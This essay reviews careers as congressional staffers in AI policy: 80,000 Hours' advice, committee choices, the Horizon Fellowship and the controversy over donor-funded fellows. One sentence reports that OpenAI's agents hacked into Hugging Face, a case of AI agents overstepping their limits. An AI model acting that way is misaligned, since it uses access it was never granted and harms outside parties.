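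In November 2025, 80,000 Hours suggested congressional jobs and fellowships to people who expect the key AI decisions within three to five years, which meant between late 2028 and late 2030. The engineer would be in place in time. The graduate in the House would become a legislative assistant partway through this period, and the graduate in the Senate would become one at the end of it or later. Neither graduate would be likely to get a committee job before the period ended.

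So the advice works well for people who already have some expertise, and much less well for new graduates, the group Batty most encourages to start in Congress. 80,000 Hours partly answers this problem by saying that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. A legislative correspondent in an office that suddenly needs someone on AI may get a chance early. But that depends on luck, and a graduate who is confident that the decisions will come before 2030 should look first for a job that involves AI from the start.

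### Choosing an office

There are good reasons for the rule of thumb that favours the Senate, committees and the majority. A single senator can stall a bill or demand concessions more easily than a single representative can. Senate staff usually cover fewer subjects each, and senators' six-year terms give them more job security. But promotion is slower in the Senate, and with larger staffs, each person gets less of the senator's attention. Committee jobs are harder to get, and a majority may not last.

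Differences between offices matter most to junior staff. Some offices let them write bills and lead meetings, while others run everything from the top, and the only reliable way to find out is to ask people who have worked there. A job with a member who chairs a relevant committee is a good compromise because, Batty thinks, it makes a later move to the committee's staff more likely.

The table below compares the committees that 80,000 Hours names for AI in its 2026 review with the 2018 list:

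| Committee | Work on AI | On the 2018 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Research, industry standards, competition with China | Yes |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Federal science agencies and national laboratories, emerging technology | Yes |
| House Energy and Commerce | Commercial regulation, consumer protection | No |
| Senate Judiciary | Harms, safety, deepfakes, algorithmic bias | No |
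| House Judiciary's subcommittee on courts, intellectual property and AI | Mostly copyright and patents | No |
| Armed Services (both chambers) | Autonomous weapons, defence procurement, military cyber systems | Yes |
| Intelligence (both chambers) | Competition with China, cyber intelligence | Yes |
| Appropriations (both chambers) | Money for research, programmes and agencies | Yes |

The newer list leaves out House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, the two committees that handle export control law, even though 80,000 Hours calls export controls on chips central to current US policy towards China on AI. Both are worth adding for someone who cares most about chips.

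Elections also affect hiring. When a chamber changes hands, the new majority has more staff posts to fill, and the other party has to let experienced people go. Applicants from the party that gained the chamber can expect more openings than usual in the first months of the new Congress, as Chon found after the 2006 midterms. Applicants from the party that lost it may have to compete with former committee staff. The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027, and new members of both parties will need to fill whole offices, so early 2027 is a better time to apply than the summer.

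### Congress or somewhere else

Batty sees senior jobs in the executive branch as the better long-term aim, and cites George Tenet as an example. Tenet started as a legislative assistant and joined the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose chairman, David Boren, promoted him to staff director over people with more seniority. Boren later recommended him to Bill Clinton's transition team, and Tenet ended up running the CIA. Few staffers have careers like that, and the review's figures on elected office show how misleading success stories can be. Of the 535 members of the Congress that sat from 2015 to 2017, 102 had once been staffers, but 80,000 Hours estimates that a random former staffer has a 1 in 330 chance of ever winning a seat.

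Influential executive branch jobs are hard to get straight away, and White House posts mostly go to people with years of experience elsewhere. In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior role usually takes a long time. Political appointees have more influence, but they nearly always need ties to the president's party, so a Democratic staffer would probably have to wait until at least January 2029. Federal agencies do tend to offer more regular hours, better job security and narrower portfolios than Congress.

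Think tanks suit people who would rather do research than negotiate. People can work on AI there straight away, but think tanks have no formal power, and 80,000 Hours describes their impact as sometimes very high but generally sporadic. It thinks three years in Congress often signals more practical knowledge of policy and politics than three years at a think tank. But many junior congressional staffers come from think tanks, so people can start at one and move to Congress later. For someone with technical training who expects the big AI decisions soon and hasn't won a fellowship, a think tank is probably the better place to start.

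## Recruiting for AI governance through Congress, and the objections

Readers of Batty's review who want to work in Congress can apply for a one-to-one call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who may introduce them to people in the field, and can look for openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. They can find practical advice in the *Working in Congress* guides, published in 2021 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, or on the newer Emerging Tech Policy Careers site, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon also places technologists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Fellowship, and some fellows then move into permanent staff jobs.

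The steps are connected, though nobody has to take all of them. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 names the Horizon Fellowship as one of the placements the organisation is "particularly excited about". The effective altruism opportunities board also advertised the fellowship. So anyone considering the advice to work in Congress is also considering a recruitment effort with its own donors and critics.

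### The turn to AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it did not put its main effort there until 2025. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced the change on 20 March that year in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, which gives timing as the main reason. The organisation thought companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, by 2030, and that people had a better chance of influencing the outcome before governments settled the laws. It would keep its old pages online but do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours called this a bet that might not pay off and accepted that other problems would get less attention.

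The organization has since narrowed its focus. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it concentrates on "existential-scale issues" from advanced AI, such as power-seeking systems and extreme concentration of power among people. In July it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board, a decision it explains in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). About 88% of the board's users had already been clicking only or mostly on AI-related jobs since the 2025 announcement. The organization's narrower focus probably helps explain why it has updated so little of the 2018 review.

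It is hard to tell how many people 80,000 Hours has moved into policy. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reports 1,317 advising calls in 2024, with an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7. It also knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board that year. A later survey of 91 organisations found about 181 more placements. These totals don't separate policy jobs from technical research, or jobs in Congress from jobs at think tanks.

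They also don't show counterfactual impact, because someone who found a job on the board might have found it elsewhere. The figures for headhunting, in which 80,000 Hours sends employers lists of candidates, come closer to showing it. 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches from 2023 to mid-2025 and had learned of 24 placements in which the search made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. That count may rise, since 80,000 Hours can take a while to learn of a hire.

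### The Horizon Fellowship

The model for the fellowship came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship in AI and biosecurity policy. It offered training, a salary and help finding a host, and it expected most fellows to have no policy experience. Fellows placed in Congress would help draft legislation.

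Open Philanthropy supported 15 people in the first class, and most placements began in 2022. The grants totalled $2,869,940, which Open Philanthropy says covered fellows, some of their host organisations and the programme's running costs. Open Philanthropy recruited a second class for 2023 but no longer runs the fellowship, and Horizon now runs a similar one.

Horizon's placement numbers look excellent. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, evaluated Horizon after it had placed more than 50 fellows. Its report, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gives a 100% placement rate and says everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. In its 2025 call for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon counted more than 85 fellows and alumni. In a 2026 call, which appeared on a university careers site as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship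 and Launch your Tech Career*, it said over 90% of alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

Horizon's placement rate may mean very little. Under Open Philanthropy's original rules, applicants officially became fellows only once they had found a host, and those who didn't find one in time had to leave the programme. If Horizon counts fellows the same way, the rate is 100% by definition.

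The 90% figure is more informative, but it includes jobs outside Congress, and there is no comparison with people who narrowly missed a place. Anyone willing to leave a technical career for a year in Washington was probably already keen on policy. The fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers. Retention also doesn't measure whether policy got better, because a fellow can stay in government for decades without improving a law.

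TechCongress, a similar programme for technologists, gives a better idea of where fellows end up. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) lists the jobs and policy areas of fellows whom congressional offices hired. One became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI, export controls and permits for data centres. Another joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls for emerging technology. A third, a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covers emerging technology along with labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications.

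### Politico's investigation

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first of them. That sum matches the grant for the 2022 class. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows working on AI or something close to it. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing system for AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both of which 80,000 Hours recommends for AI, also had fellows.

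Critics were worried because these placements were well chosen. If staff influence law at all, these offices were among the best places to do it.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows might help write laws in which their funders have an interest. "That is a conflict of interest," he said. He also described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers, which is a stretch because Open Philanthropy is a foundation, though Lazzaro notes its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. But his main point doesn't depend on that description. A donor who believes AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong interest in AI law, even without a financial stake.

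Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's founder, and Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon is independent. Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. That may be true of the daily work, but Horizon still depends on donors, and it can make its own decisions while knowing what a large donor cares about. In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* continued the scrutiny and put the 2023 donation from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, at $11.8 million.

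Moskovitz was also funding some of the advocates who try to persuade Congress. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that, of several new, well-funded AI think tanks, most had links to effective altruism and some wanted limits on the development of advanced models. Each office directs its own fellow, but that is less reassuring when the same donor helps pay for both the advocates and some of the aides who listen to them.

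The Washington Examiner's main example shows how hard it is to trace a fellow's influence. Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to put American customers ahead of foreign ones for advanced chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many people in Washington who have nothing to do with effective altruism want to restrict chip sales to China, so Banks may well have introduced the bill without the fellow.

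Records of what each fellow drafted, and of any contact with donors about it, could settle much of this argument, though not whether a donor's beliefs, as opposed to its profits, can create a conflict of interest. Outside groups have funded congressional fellows for decades, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which presumably cares about research budgets. Someone who objects to Horizon on principle should probably object to several older programmes too.

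David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, raised the issue of disclosure. Lazzaro describes the influence as covert, which seems unfair, since Open Philanthropy named the first fellows and their hosts on its website. But a lobbyist or constituent who meets an aide is unlikely to look up who pays the aide's salary, and the office could easily tell them.

### Did the fellowship screen for beliefs?

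Zwetsloot and Levine also said that Horizon doesn't screen fellows for belief in long-term risks from AI. Horizon told the Washington Examiner much the same in 2025. But when Open Philanthropy advertised for the first class on the EA Forum in 2021, it said it would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermists think improving the prospects of future generations is one of the most important things people can do.) The other main criteria were fit for policy work and some knowledge of technology. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to expand the community working on areas of US policy that overlapped with its longtermist work.

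Horizon's denial may still be true, because Open Philanthropy wrote the criterion for its own programme and Horizon may have dropped it. But the denial can't fairly apply to the class that started in 2022, which the nearly $3 million paid for.

A programme that recruits mainly through effective altruist websites can also end up with like-minded fellows, even without screening anyone. Horizon advertises more widely, as the university careers page shows. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views vary and that some are sceptical of effective altruism. Some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones. These placements are good evidence of party balance, but Republicans and Democrats can share the same worries about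 AI. Horizon could settle the question by publishing its selection criteria and an anonymous survey of applicants and fellows.

### Future risks and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a different objection. They worried that talk of future catastrophe would draw Congress's attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. That could happen even if every fellow were open about their funding and had no conflict of interest.

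Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' work include checking AI tools for fairness and studying technology infrastructure in Africa, so not all fellows work on catastrophic risks. He chose the examples, though, and a full list of projects would be better evidence. Congress has limited time, so time spent on a small chance of disaster probably leaves less for people being harmed now, and how to divide it is a question of values.

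Concerns about present harms and long-term risk overlap more than they did in 2023. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require leading AI companies to report security breaches and dangerous capabilities. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack was a present harm and also the kind of event that people worried about long-term risk had warned about.

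### The shortage of experts

The strongest reply to the critics is that Congress has too few people who understand AI. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by Founders Pledge, said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Three years after the Politico investigation, the shortage is still severe. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no staffer employed directly by a House member appeared to work only on AI. Moran had just advertised a fellowship in his office that would change that from January 2027.

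The claim doesn't cover the Senate or committee staff. Moran told Irwin that all the other offices have someone who deals with AI when it comes up, alongside other subjects. Technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, who prepare briefings that personal staff adapt to their member's priorities. Many of these committee staff can lose their jobs when the House changes hands.

Moran isn't on the committees that handle the main AI bills. He is on the select committee on China, which has technology staff but can't amend bills or send them to the floor. Hiring his own expert gets around this. Irwin reports that other members may follow, which would create the kind of job someone following 80,000 Hours' advice would want.

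The shortage is a good argument for bringing in experts, but not necessarily for having private donors pay them. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), Max Moran of the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch, argues that Congress should rebuild its own source of expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment. The nonpartisan office opened in 1974 and studied subjects ranging from acid rain to lie detectors until Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, shut it down in 1995. Moran points out that six of the largest technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

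A new office would largely answer Stretton's objection, because Congress would be paying for the advice. It wouldn't replace staffers, who turn advice into bills and bargain over the wording. Congress would also have to fund the office every year, and has already closed its predecessor. But if the new office does open, it would suit technologists who want to advise Congress without choosing a party.
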